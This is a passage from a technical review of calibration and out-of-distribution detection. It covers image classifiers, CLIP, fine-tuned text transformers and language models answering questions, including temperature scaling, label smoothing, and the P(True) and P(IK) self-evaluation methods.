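Minderer and colleagues studied the choice between a more accurate model and a better calibrated one for a system that can abstain, for example by passing an image to a doctor. Each abstention carries a fixed penalty, and a wrong answer carries a larger one.

Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks, the larger of which had an error rate 8 percentage points lower but an ECE 0.9 points higher. The larger network had a lower cost at every cost ratio they tested, as long as the system abstained on no more than 70% of images. In the other families, the more accurate model also had a lower cost at practical abstention rates. The same was true between a ViT and a ResNeXt-WSL network, even though the more accurate model's error rate was only about 3 points lower and its ECE was about 3 points higher. They therefore recommend the most accurate model for this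 kind of task.

However, calibration can have little effect on the test's result, because the test compares the models at the same abstention rate. The result then depends on the models' accuracy and on how well they rank cases by certainty, as with the clinic that has time to review only its 50 least certain scans.

Calibration matters more if the clinic sets a confidence threshold in advance. Even then, an ECE difference of 0.9 points probably wouldn't change the choice of model, but some newer networks have much larger calibration errors.

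### Underconfidence in newer networks

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six public ImageNet classifiers. They called three traditional (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin) and three current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). BEiT and EVA are transformers that learned to fill in hidden parts of images before they learned to classify. Hekler and colleagues fitted corrections on 10% of ImageNet's validation set and measured ECE on the rest with 15 equal-mass bins.

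The newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated before correction. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the ViT. ConvNeXt was underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had found overconfidence. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

Temperature scaling corrected most of this. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%, so ConvNeXt, the more accurate network, ended up slightly better calibrated. Isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves, both more flexible than temperature scaling, did even better on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling barely changed Swin's ECE.

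The newer networks became better calibrated under shift, which earlier studies would not have predicted. On ImageNetV2, their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of the traditional networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The newer networks' ECE also fell as the corruption in ImageNet-C grew more severe, even though their accuracy declined. Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which cancels some of the original error in an underconfident network.

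Such a network has a lower ECE under shift because its confidence was too low for clean images and happened to match its accuracy on harder ones. The lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that its confidence is a better guide to which predictions are likely to be wrong.

### When correction makes things worse

The same offset explains why a temperature fitted on clean images can worsen calibration on corrupted ones. Suppose a two-class network always has a gap of 1.21 between its logits on clean images. Its confidence is 0.77, but it is right 86% of the time, so the best temperature is 0.67. On corrupted images the gap falls to 1.0 and accuracy falls to 70%. The network's confidence there would be 0.73 without scaling, but the fitted temperature raises it to 0.82, which is further from its accuracy.

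| | Accuracy | Confidence before correction | Confidence at T = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Corrupted images | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The correction removes the error on clean images but increases the overconfidence on corrupted images from 3 percentage points to 12.

Hekler and colleagues observed this most clearly in EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 points at corruption level 4 and by 3.4 points at level 5. The other three corrections also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels. Correction worsened its calibration even on ImageNetV2, a much milder shift. ConvNeXt still benefited from correction on ImageNetV2 but not on ImageNet-A. The older ResNet and ViT, which were initially overconfident, improved on both sets.

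On these two sets, the newer networks had lower ECEs after correction than the older ones, even where correction had raised their ECEs. If a network is underconfident on the data used to fit the temperature, the fitted temperature will be below 1 and will raise confidence on every input, including those on which the network is already overconfident. An engineer could detect this problem by testing the correction on a few labelled examples of the expected shift.

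Some recent methods are designed to correct for the shift itself. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports uncorrected ECEs above 55% for classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches. Its method often reduced them to below 15%, on networks including convolutional designs and transformers. A calibration error of 15% is still too large for most decisions that depend on a confidence threshold.

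### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues then retrained four of the designs on four sets of medical images: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 scans of the retina. All the networks started from weights learned on ImageNet.

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, ViT and BEiT, on all four datasets. Minderer and colleagues' view of architecture would suggest the opposite. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks did better because their filters are good at finding local patterns such as edges and textures, which often matter in medical images, but they did not test this explanation. The breast ultrasound result is less certain than the others because only part of a set of 780 images was available for testing.

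Correction helped substantially on the skin images but less on the other three sets. Temperature scaling and a variant of it were the most reliable methods, although more flexible corrections had worked better on ImageNet. The difference may be because flexible corrections need more held-out examples than most medical datasets can provide.

Hekler and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners. This time ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The architectures were the same as in the ImageNet tests but the final training was different, so Hekler and colleagues conclude that training rather than architecture caused the unusual fall in ECE under shift on ImageNet. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the corrupted skin images.

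### How far the two studies agree

Hekler and colleagues present their ImageNet results as contradicting those of Minderer and colleagues, who found in 2021 that accuracy and calibration improved together. The results conflict mostly on confidence before temperature scaling. After scaling, ConvNeXt is both more accurate and slightly better calibrated than the ViT, which fits the 2021 findings.

Minderer and colleagues had also found that one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, behaved like the newer networks. It was underconfident on clean images, and its ECE fell as corruption increased. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with corruption, like every other family's. It was the only family in the comparison trained with label smoothing, which lowers confidence by softening the training labels.

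To test this explanation, Minderer and colleagues trained one EfficientNet design with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how severe the corruption was. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. They therefore advise training without label smoothing and correcting the probabilities afterwards.

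Pinto and colleagues found a similar pattern in Swin-B, which had an ECE of 8.4% on ordinary photographs and 2.2% on cartoons and sculptures. They don't say whether the model was underconfident, but that would explain the fall.

Softened labels are thus a plausible cause of the underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found. They mention augmentation, regularisation, architecture and pretraining data as possible causes, but did not test these separately. That would require training many large networks, changing one feature at a time.

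Their conclusion about a whole generation of models is also based on three networks. Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.9% for ConvNeXt-B, while Hekler and colleagues measured 9.4% for a network with the same name and nominally the same pretraining. Vishniakov and colleagues described their ConvNeXt as only slightly underconfident. Differences in weights or image preparation could explain the different results. A developer can't infer a network's calibration from its name or year and has to measure it.

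### Classifiers that read their labels

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which converts an image into one vector and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into another, then measures how similar they are. To classify an image, the user chooses the classes by writing a phrase for each one, and the model scales the similarities and applies the softmax. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

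CLIP normally multiplies the similarity between an image and each label by 100 to get the logits. If an image has similarities of 0.25 with "dog", 0.23 with "cat" and 0.20 with "fox", the logits are 25, 23 and 20, and the confidence in "dog" is 0.88. Adding "wolf" to the list, with a similarity of 0.245, lowers that confidence to 0.57. CLIP's confidence therefore depends on which labels the user supplies, and a temperature that suits one list might not suit another.

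Studies disagree about how well CLIP is calibrated before correction. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy, but Vishniakov and colleagues later found their CLIP models overconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R. Vishniakov's group suggests that the results differ because the earlier study used OpenAI's original models, while their own came from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction.

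Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether one temperature per model would work for many lists of labels. They fitted each model's temperature on ImageNet, using a single phrase, and applied it to three other datasets with 10, 100 and 397 classes. The table compares the average ECE, in per cent, with this temperature, with no correction and with a separate temperature for each dataset.

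| Image network | Training pairs | No correction | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 400 million | 6.34 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| ViT-L-14 | 400 million | 6.68 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| ViT-H-14 | 2 billion | 3.67 | 2.47 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 million | 26.69 | 7.60 | 2.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 million | 26.56 | 6.18 | 3.31 |

Reusing a temperature fitted on another dataset helped every model, but fitting a separate one for each dataset cut the remaining error by 46% to 66%. Each model's best temperature was similar across datasets and phrases, at about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another. The ResNets did poorly, but they also had far less training data, so their results don't show that transformers make better calibrated CLIP models.

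In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 35 vision-language models, including CLIP and several later designs, and compared them with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on photographs, sketches and other renditions. Before temperature scaling, the vision-language models were not consistently better calibrated than the classifiers. Scaling lowered the vision-language models' average ECE to about 5% but raised that of the ImageNet classifiers to about 15%.

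Two related papers, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) and *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), report that zero-shot CLIP models were also better calibrated after temperature scaling than versions fine-tuned for a particular task. One possible reason is that a classifier trained on ImageNet fits its images unusually well, so a temperature fitted on them reflects the classifier's best performance. A zero-shot model has not been trained specifically on ImageNet, so its errors there may be more typical of its errors elsewhere.

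Tu and colleagues also tested temperatures on labels different from those used to fit them. A temperature fitted on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 considerably reduced the ECE on sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes. Fitting on broad classes such as "bag" and testing on narrow ones such as "backpack", or the reverse, also reduced it considerably, although fitting at the same level of detail worked somewhat better. The fit needed only 40 to 50 images, even for a task with 1,000 classes, most of which had no example. So few images are enough because the fit estimates a single number. Methods with separate parameters for each class, such as vector scaling, can't be carried over to a new list of labels.

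Where no labelled images were available, Tu and colleagues generated them. A language model wrote descriptions of each class, and an image generator used the descriptions to produce one picture per class. Temperatures fitted on these pictures reduced the average ECE on sketches from 17% to 7%. ECE fell from 16% to 4% for one group of classes but only from 22% to 12% for another.

The choice of images and labels used to fit the temperature still matters. Tu and colleagues found that visual similarity between the fitting data and the target data predicted the remaining error only weakly, and that similarity between the labels was also a factor. They did not test models such as LLaVA, which combine an image network with a large language model and answer in text. Those models don't automatically produce a probability for each class, so there are no class logits to divide by a temperature.

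## Do the methods carry over to language models that classify text or choose among options?

A language model acts as a classifier when its task allows only a short list of answers, because each answer gets a probability and one is right. Calibration errors, temperature scaling and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) all apply to such a model with little change, but how well they work depends on how the prompt presents the answers. Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to define for models trained on much of the web.

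### Text models before large-scale pretraining

Language software often works in stages. One program might label each word as a noun, verb and so on, then pass the labels to another program that detects events. If the first program is overconfident, the second gives too little weight to other possible labels. For this reason, Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, proposed checking the probabilities of text models directly. Most of these probabilities lie near 0 or 1, so the researchers used equal-mass bins of about 5,000 predictions each. They reported the root-mean-square calibration error, with a confidence interval calculated by simulating sampling noise.

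The first task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a smiley before it was removed. Naive Bayes and logistic regression did about equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 73.8% and 72.9%. But naive Bayes had a calibration error of 0.105, compared with 0.041 for logistic regression. Both models gave probabilities that were too extreme. Those from naive Bayes were more extreme because it counts "happy" and "birthday" as two separate signs of a smiley, even though the words often appear together.

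The second task was to label each word in newspaper articles with one of 47 parts of speech. Nguyen and O'Connor compared two older methods, a hidden Markov model and a conditional random field. They trained the conditional random field on less data so that both models labeled about 88.7% of words correctly. The hidden Markov model was very underconfident and the conditional random field was overconfident, though the conditional random field had the lower calibration error overall and on 39 of the 47 labels. So two text models with equal accuracy could need opposite corrections.

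### Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa

By 2020 many text classifiers were pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. These models are first trained to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. An engineer then adds a layer that outputs one logit per class and fine-tunes the network on labelled examples. The result is an ordinary softmax classifier, so temperature scaling works the same way as it does for image classifiers.

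Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned both networks on three tasks, each with a second test set that has the same kind of labels but shifted inputs:

- **Inference:** The network judges whether one sentence implies another, as in ChaosNLI. The training data are SNLI, and the shifted set is MNLI, which covers other kinds of text.
- **Paraphrase:** The network decides whether two questions from the website Quora (QQP) mean the same. The shifted set, TwitterPPDB, contains pairs of tweets.
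- **Common sense:** The network picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence (SWAG). The shifted set, HellaSWAG, exploits statistical biases in pretrained models.

The table gives ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling, separated by an arrow. Desai and Durrett fitted every temperature in the table on unshifted data.

| Test set | BERT, ordinary training | BERT, label smoothing | RoBERTa, ordinary training | RoBERTa, label smoothing |
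|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.12 → 8.37 | 1.93 → 0.84 | 6.38 → 8.70 |
| QQP | 2.71 → 0.97 | 6.33 → 8.16 | 2.33 → 0.88 | 6.11 → 8.69 |
| SWAG | 2.49 → 0.85 | 10.01 → 10.89 | 1.76 → 0.76 | 8.81 → 11.40 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 7.03 → 3.61 | 3.74 → 4.05 | 3.62 → 1.46 | 4.50 → 5.93 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 8.51 → 7.15 | 6.30 → 5.78 | 9.55 → 7.86 | 8.91 → 5.31 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.62 → 12.83 | 5.73 → 5.34 | 11.93 → 11.22 | 2.14 → 2.23 |

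With ordinary training, BERT and RoBERTa were fairly well calibrated on unshifted data even without correction, and temperature scaling reduced their ECE to about 1%. Pretraining did not improve calibration on every dataset. ESIM, a much smaller network without a pretrained transformer, had an ECE of only 1.3% on SNLI and was no worse calibrated than either of them on the tweets. But its ECE on MNLI was 12.8%, far above theirs.

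Temperature scaling barely improved calibration on HellaSWAG. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG but 3.61 on HellaSWAG, so a temperature fitted on SWAG was far too low for HellaSWAG. Label smoothing did much better there because it lowers confidence everywhere, and the ordinarily trained RoBERTa answered only 42% of HellaSWAG questions correctly. However, label smoothing also led to an ECE of 6% to 10% on unshifted data. Shift likewise improved the calibration of underconfident image classifiers.

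Temperature scaling made Desai and Durrett's label-smoothed networks worse on all three unshifted test sets. They don't explain why, and the result is puzzling because temperature scaling can usually correct underconfidence with a T below 1, and it improved image networks trained with label smoothing. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) reports nearly the reverse of their unshifted results. Label smoothing and focal loss improved calibration on every dataset, while temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 0.05 to 0.24 on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels. Neither label smoothing nor temperature scaling is safe to apply to a text classifier without checking the result on held-out data.

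### Answers several words long

Other language models write their answer instead of choosing a class. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether the probabilities of such models are calibrated when a question comes with a list of possible answers. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Jiang and colleagues divided each answer's probability by the sum for all the candidates:

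confidence in answer Y = P(Y | question) / Σ P(Y′ | question), summed over all candidates Y′

Their main model was UnifiedQA, a version of the pretrained model T5 further trained on many question-answering datasets. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it assigned a confidence of 1.00 to "respiration" and 0.00 to the correct answer, "photosynthesis".

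They first fine-tuned the model with a loss that pushes the correct answer's score above the other candidates' by a fixed margin, then added other corrections. Decision trees estimated the confidence from features such as the question's length. The paraphrasing method added up the probabilities of different wordings of each answer, and the retrieval method put the start of a relevant Wikipedia article into the prompt. The table shows ECE in per cent for the 3-billion-parameter version.

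| Method | New datasets | Harder questions on many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 9.5 | 22.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a margin | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| … and temperature scaling | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| … and decision trees | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| … and paraphrases | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| … and retrieved text | 5.1 | 13.0 |
| … and temperature, paraphrases and retrieved text | 4.4 | 7.9 |

Temperature scaling alone did nearly as well as the full combination, which lowered accuracy on the new datasets from 76.9% to 74.8%. When the model had to copy its answer from a passage, even the best method reduced the ECE only from 11.4% to 10.3%, perhaps because the candidates were phrases to which the model had given high probability, rather than a list written by people.

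Under shift, the fitted temperature was too high, the opposite of what usually happens with images, where a temperature fitted on ordinary images is too low for shifted ones. The combined method used a T of 1.35, fitted on one group of datasets, but the best value for the new datasets was 1.13, so it overcorrected. The new datasets were easier for UnifiedQA, which was more accurate and better calibrated on them than on the datasets used for fitting.

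The 11-billion-parameter version was more accurate and had a lower ECE, 6.7% on the new datasets and 17.5% on the harder questions. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with Guo and colleagues' finding that larger image networks were worse calibrated. They suggest that language models, unlike the networks trained on CIFAR-100, are not limited by a small training dataset. For fine-tuned classifiers, however, *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites a study by Dan and Roth in which smaller pretrained transformers gave more reliable predictions.

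### Why letters help

The wording of an answer can distort its probability. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about a character's attitude was "devoted". The model gave that word a probability of 0.04 but gave its synonym "dedicated" 0.94. Long answers also tend to get low probabilities, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are each below 1.

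Suppose a model is asked to name the first president of the United States and gives "Washington" a probability of 0.5, "George Washington" 0.3 and "John Adams" 0.2. It puts 0.8 on the right person. But if the only options are "George Washington" and "John Adams", its confidence in the first is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by listing the options in the prompt with the letters A, B, C and so on, and reading only the probabilities of the letters. This recreates the setting of an image classifier, with a short list of options, exactly one correct answer, and one logit per option. Because a single token represents each option, all options have the same length and different wordings no longer compete with each other.

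They tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The questions came from BIG Bench (a large, varied collection of tasks), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and three other tests. They computed ECE with ten equal-mass bins, using only the model's top answer to each question.

The largest models were well calibrated without correction, even on a difficult test of logic and on questions designed to invite common misconceptions. Calibration almost always improved with model size. Putting five solved questions before the new one improved calibration further. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full, as BIG Bench normally requires.

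These models were trained to predict the next token by minimising NLL on a vast amount of text, and the answer to a lettered exam question is the next token. If Błasiok and colleagues' argument about large datasets applies, the models should be well calibrated on text like their training data. That doesn't guarantee good calibration on exam questions, and the smaller models' higher calibration errors show that the format alone isn't enough. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks, even though both improved with model size.

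### None of the above

Lettered answer options also have the image classifier's main limitation, because their probabilities sum to one even if every option is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues tested a natural remedy, making the last option "none of the above", and found that both accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help.

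A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by picking the option that fits best. When "none of the above" is an option, the model must also determine whether the best of the other options is good enough. Good calibration on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect when none of the answers offered is correct.

Kadavath and colleagues had more success asking about one proposed answer at a time, with "true" and "false" as the lettered options. The largest model was well calibrated on this task except for probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. They later used the same format, called P(True), for answers the model had written itself.

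### Newer open models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration on MMLU for six open base models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Base model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 62.8 | 6.64 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 74.0 | 5.72 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 67.7 | 4.25 |
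| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 81.4 | 3.97 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 49.5 | 6.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 73.0 | 10.28 |

Most of these errors are modest for uncorrected models. Larger models had slightly lower errors in two families, but the larger Gemma model had a clearly higher error than the smaller one, so the trend that Kadavath and colleagues found does not hold for every family. The post-trained versions were more accurate but worse calibrated in all six cases.

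These values are not directly comparable with those of Kadavath and colleagues, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the probabilities of all four options, not just the top one. Suppose a model always gives its favourite option 0.70 and each of the others 0.10, and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE on the favourites alone is 0.10. The other three options are each correct 13.3% of the time, so the gap between their probability and their accuracy is 0.033. They supply three quarters of the probabilities counted, so the ECE over all options is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.033, or 0.05. Jiang and colleagues also counted every candidate, so their calibration errors may look small for the same reason.

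Calibration can be much worse when a base model has to write out a label than when it has to choose a letter. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting 500 requests by what the user wanted, and took the confidence from the probability of the generated text. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an ECE of 39.6%, compared with 6.6% on lettered questions. Two Qwen2.5 base models had ECEs of 17.3% and 22.0%. The tasks and the way of counting also differ, so the format may not account for the whole gap, but Kadavath and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on BIG Bench.

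Lettered options also don't guarantee good calibration after post-training. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that option probabilities were highly calibrated for most of the open models it tested, but badly misleading for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, repeated the 2016 test of the MSP with newer text classifiers. They trained each one to classify the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2, then tested it on texts from five other sources, including newsgroup posts, captions and news sentences. Few of these texts have a clear sentiment, so they are better outliers for these classifiers than reviews of restaurants or products would be.

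The table gives the AUROC for two of the sources and the average for all five. The last column gives the average false alarm rate, the share of film reviews that the detector flags when its cutoff is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts.

| Classifier | AUROC, newsgroups | AUROC, captions | AUROC, average | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 17 | 77 | 54.2 | 88.4 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 44 | 55 | 49.3 | 92.2 |
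| Convolutional with GloVe | 64 | 73 | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| BERT Base | 83 | 93 | 88.1 | 33.0 |
| BERT Large | 87 | 91 | 88.4 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa | 90 | 89 | 88.7 | 43.0 |

The first three classifiers don't use a pretrained transformer, although word2vec and GloVe are word vectors learned from large collections of text. The bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, was usually more confident about newsgroup posts than about film reviews. One possible reason is that the posts are longer and give the model more words to use as evidence.

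Pretrained transformers were much better. Without auxiliary outliers, they reached AUROCs close to the 89.3 that Outlier Exposure had achieved for an older film-review classifier on a different mix of outliers. But they still flagged 30% to 43% of ordinary reviews, which would make them of little use in practice. RoBERTa had the best average AUROC but more false alarms than either BERT model, so the ranking again depends on the measure.

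Hendrycks and colleagues could only partly explain the improvement. They suggest that the variety of the pretraining text and the fill-in-the-blank training may both contribute. The amount of text alone does not explain it, since BERT learned from less text (about 3 billion tokens) than GloVe (about 840 billion). The same paper found that pretrained transformers lost less accuracy on shifted text than older models did. But Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, found that pretrained transformers were less robust than traditional models on noisy data.

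### Detectors for models that write

A model that writes summaries or translations has no class probabilities, so the usual MSP can't be computed. One substitute is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, on average per token. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested it in *AP-OOD* on a model trained to summarise BBC news. They used the perplexity of the model's summaries to detect inputs from four other sources, and the average AUROC was only 64. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail it was 42, below the 50 expected from guessing.

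Distances between internal representations worked better. The model turns every token into a vector. An earlier method averages these vectors over the whole text and computes the Mahalanobis distance between the result and the average for the training texts. It had an average AUROC of 88 when applied to the articles themselves.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that averaging can hide exactly what makes a text unusual. Suppose familiar texts contain one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts contain one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0). Their detector, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

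weighted average = Σₛ aₛzₛ, with a = softmax(β · wᵀz₁, β · wᵀz₂, …)

Here zₛ is the vector of token s, w is a direction that the detector learns from familiar texts, and β controls how much more weight goes to the tokens that point furthest in that direction. With w = (1, 1) and a large β, the familiar text's weighted average is close to (1, 1), whose dot product with w is 2. Both tokens of the unfamiliar text have a dot product of 0 with w, so their weighted average does too. The detector measures this difference in several learned directions and adds up the squares.

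On the summarisation task, AP-OOD raised the average AUROC to 99 and cut the FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar articles accepted, from the best earlier method's 27.8% to 4.7%. On English-to-French translation, the FPR@95 fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so AP-OOD still accepted most unfamiliar sentences.

Hofmann and colleagues tested models trained for one task, not general-purpose chatbots. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study of larger models, the LLaMA family, in which fine-tuning on the familiar data improved detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used language models to write artificial outliers for training text classifiers. On nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, this greatly reduced the false positive rate, in some cases to zero.

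### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

If a classifier was trained on film reviews, anyone can check whether a text resembles its training data. According to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), large language models are trained on so much text that it is difficult to say what a model has not seen, and this is the main reason there is little research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for them.

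One way around the difficulty is to control all of the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain practically no spelling mistakes. The researchers then added typos, which were new to the model. This gives a clean experiment, but no one can repeat it on a model already trained on much of the web, typos included.

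Hofmann and colleagues instead call an input x out-of-distribution for a task if its density under the task's own data, p(x), is below a chosen threshold. By this definition, a recipe is out-of-distribution for a news summariser even if the model read thousands of recipes during pretraining. That suits a company that wants its summariser to reject recipes, but the pretrained model might summarise some of them well. In other cases rejection is justified. Hofmann and colleagues cite a model trained on BBC articles that often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

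Some papers use "out-of-distribution" for much smaller changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) applies it to multiple-choice questions with an added distracting option, and to a passage of 128 words where the other prompts have 10 to 64. These inputs still have correct answers, so they are cases of distribution shift. Most of the changes listed for language models in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) are also distribution shift, including a new subject area and a word with a new slang meaning. According to that survey, performance can drop abruptly when the change is severe, for example with another language or highly specialised jargon.

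A general-purpose model is supposed to accept almost any text, so it should reject few inputs merely for being unusual. It can also give wrong answers to questions on familiar subjects. Detecting wrong answers is therefore usually more useful than detecting new inputs. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies OOD detectors to this task. It treats each choice of the next token as a classification among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and adapts scores designed for image classifiers to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. The paper reports strong results on reasoning tasks, using a single answer and no extra training.

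## How can a language model's confidence in a free-text answer be estimated?

A language model that writes its answer freely can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of a particular text is not the probability that the answer is right. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and a model would give one of four replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.25 |
| It's Paris | 0.22 |
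| The capital of France is Paris | 0.18 |
| Rome | 0.35 |

"Rome" is the most likely single text, but the other three replies all mean Paris and have a combined probability of 0.65. The text "It's Paris" has a probability of 0.22, about a third of the probability the model gives to Paris as the answer.

Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes most of the penalty on long replies, and Kadavath and colleagues found that the average helps somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones. But it still doesn't add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, and it need not equal the probability that the answer is right. When a question has no lettered options, researchers mostly use one of four substitutes.

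### Asking the model to judge its own answer

The first substitute is P(True). The model writes an answer, sampled at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. It then receives a second prompt with the question and the proposed answer, and has to label the answer (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives option A. Kadavath and colleagues had already used this format successfully on answers written by people.

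Models had more difficulty judging their own answers. Without solved examples from the same task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. On arithmetic, it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. Models of every size found the answers of smaller models easier to judge, possibly because a model already assigns high probability to the answers it generates itself. Adding 20 solved examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration and had less effect on the AUROC.

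Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own answers before asking whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model must judge whether "James Monroe" is right. The list shows it the alternatives and that Jefferson came up more often.

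This significantly improved the judgments on trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, a test of filling in a missing word in a story. It helped less with computer programs and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which both require long answers. Combining the five samples with 20 solved examples gave the best Brier score on every task. But these Brier scores are a poor guide to differences between model sizes. The smallest models almost never wrote a working program, so they could get an excellent score by giving every program a P(True) near zero.

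### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly, made without a proposed answer. To train a language model to produce this estimate, Kadavath and colleagues added one extra output and fine-tuned the whole network. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The loss on those 30 copies is lowest when P(IK) is 20/30, so the model learns to predict its own success rate.

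The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model, with the AUROC in per cent. One version was trained to predict P(IK) on trivia questions alone, and the other on the first four tasks in the table. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 86.4 | 0.151 | 87.3 | 0.145 |
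| Arithmetic | 92.8 | 0.194 | 98.7 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 60.6 | 0.431 | 85.3 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7 | 0.164 | 88.1 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 62.4 | 0.200 | 75.2 | 0.121 |

When the model had trained only on trivia, P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on the other tasks. On arithmetic, the probabilities were off, but P(IK) still ranked the questions well, as the high AUROC shows. A correction such as Platt's, fitted on some arithmetic questions, could probably remove much of that error. It could not fix the ranking on LAMBADA, which was only a little better than guessing. P(IK) was low for almost every question there, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

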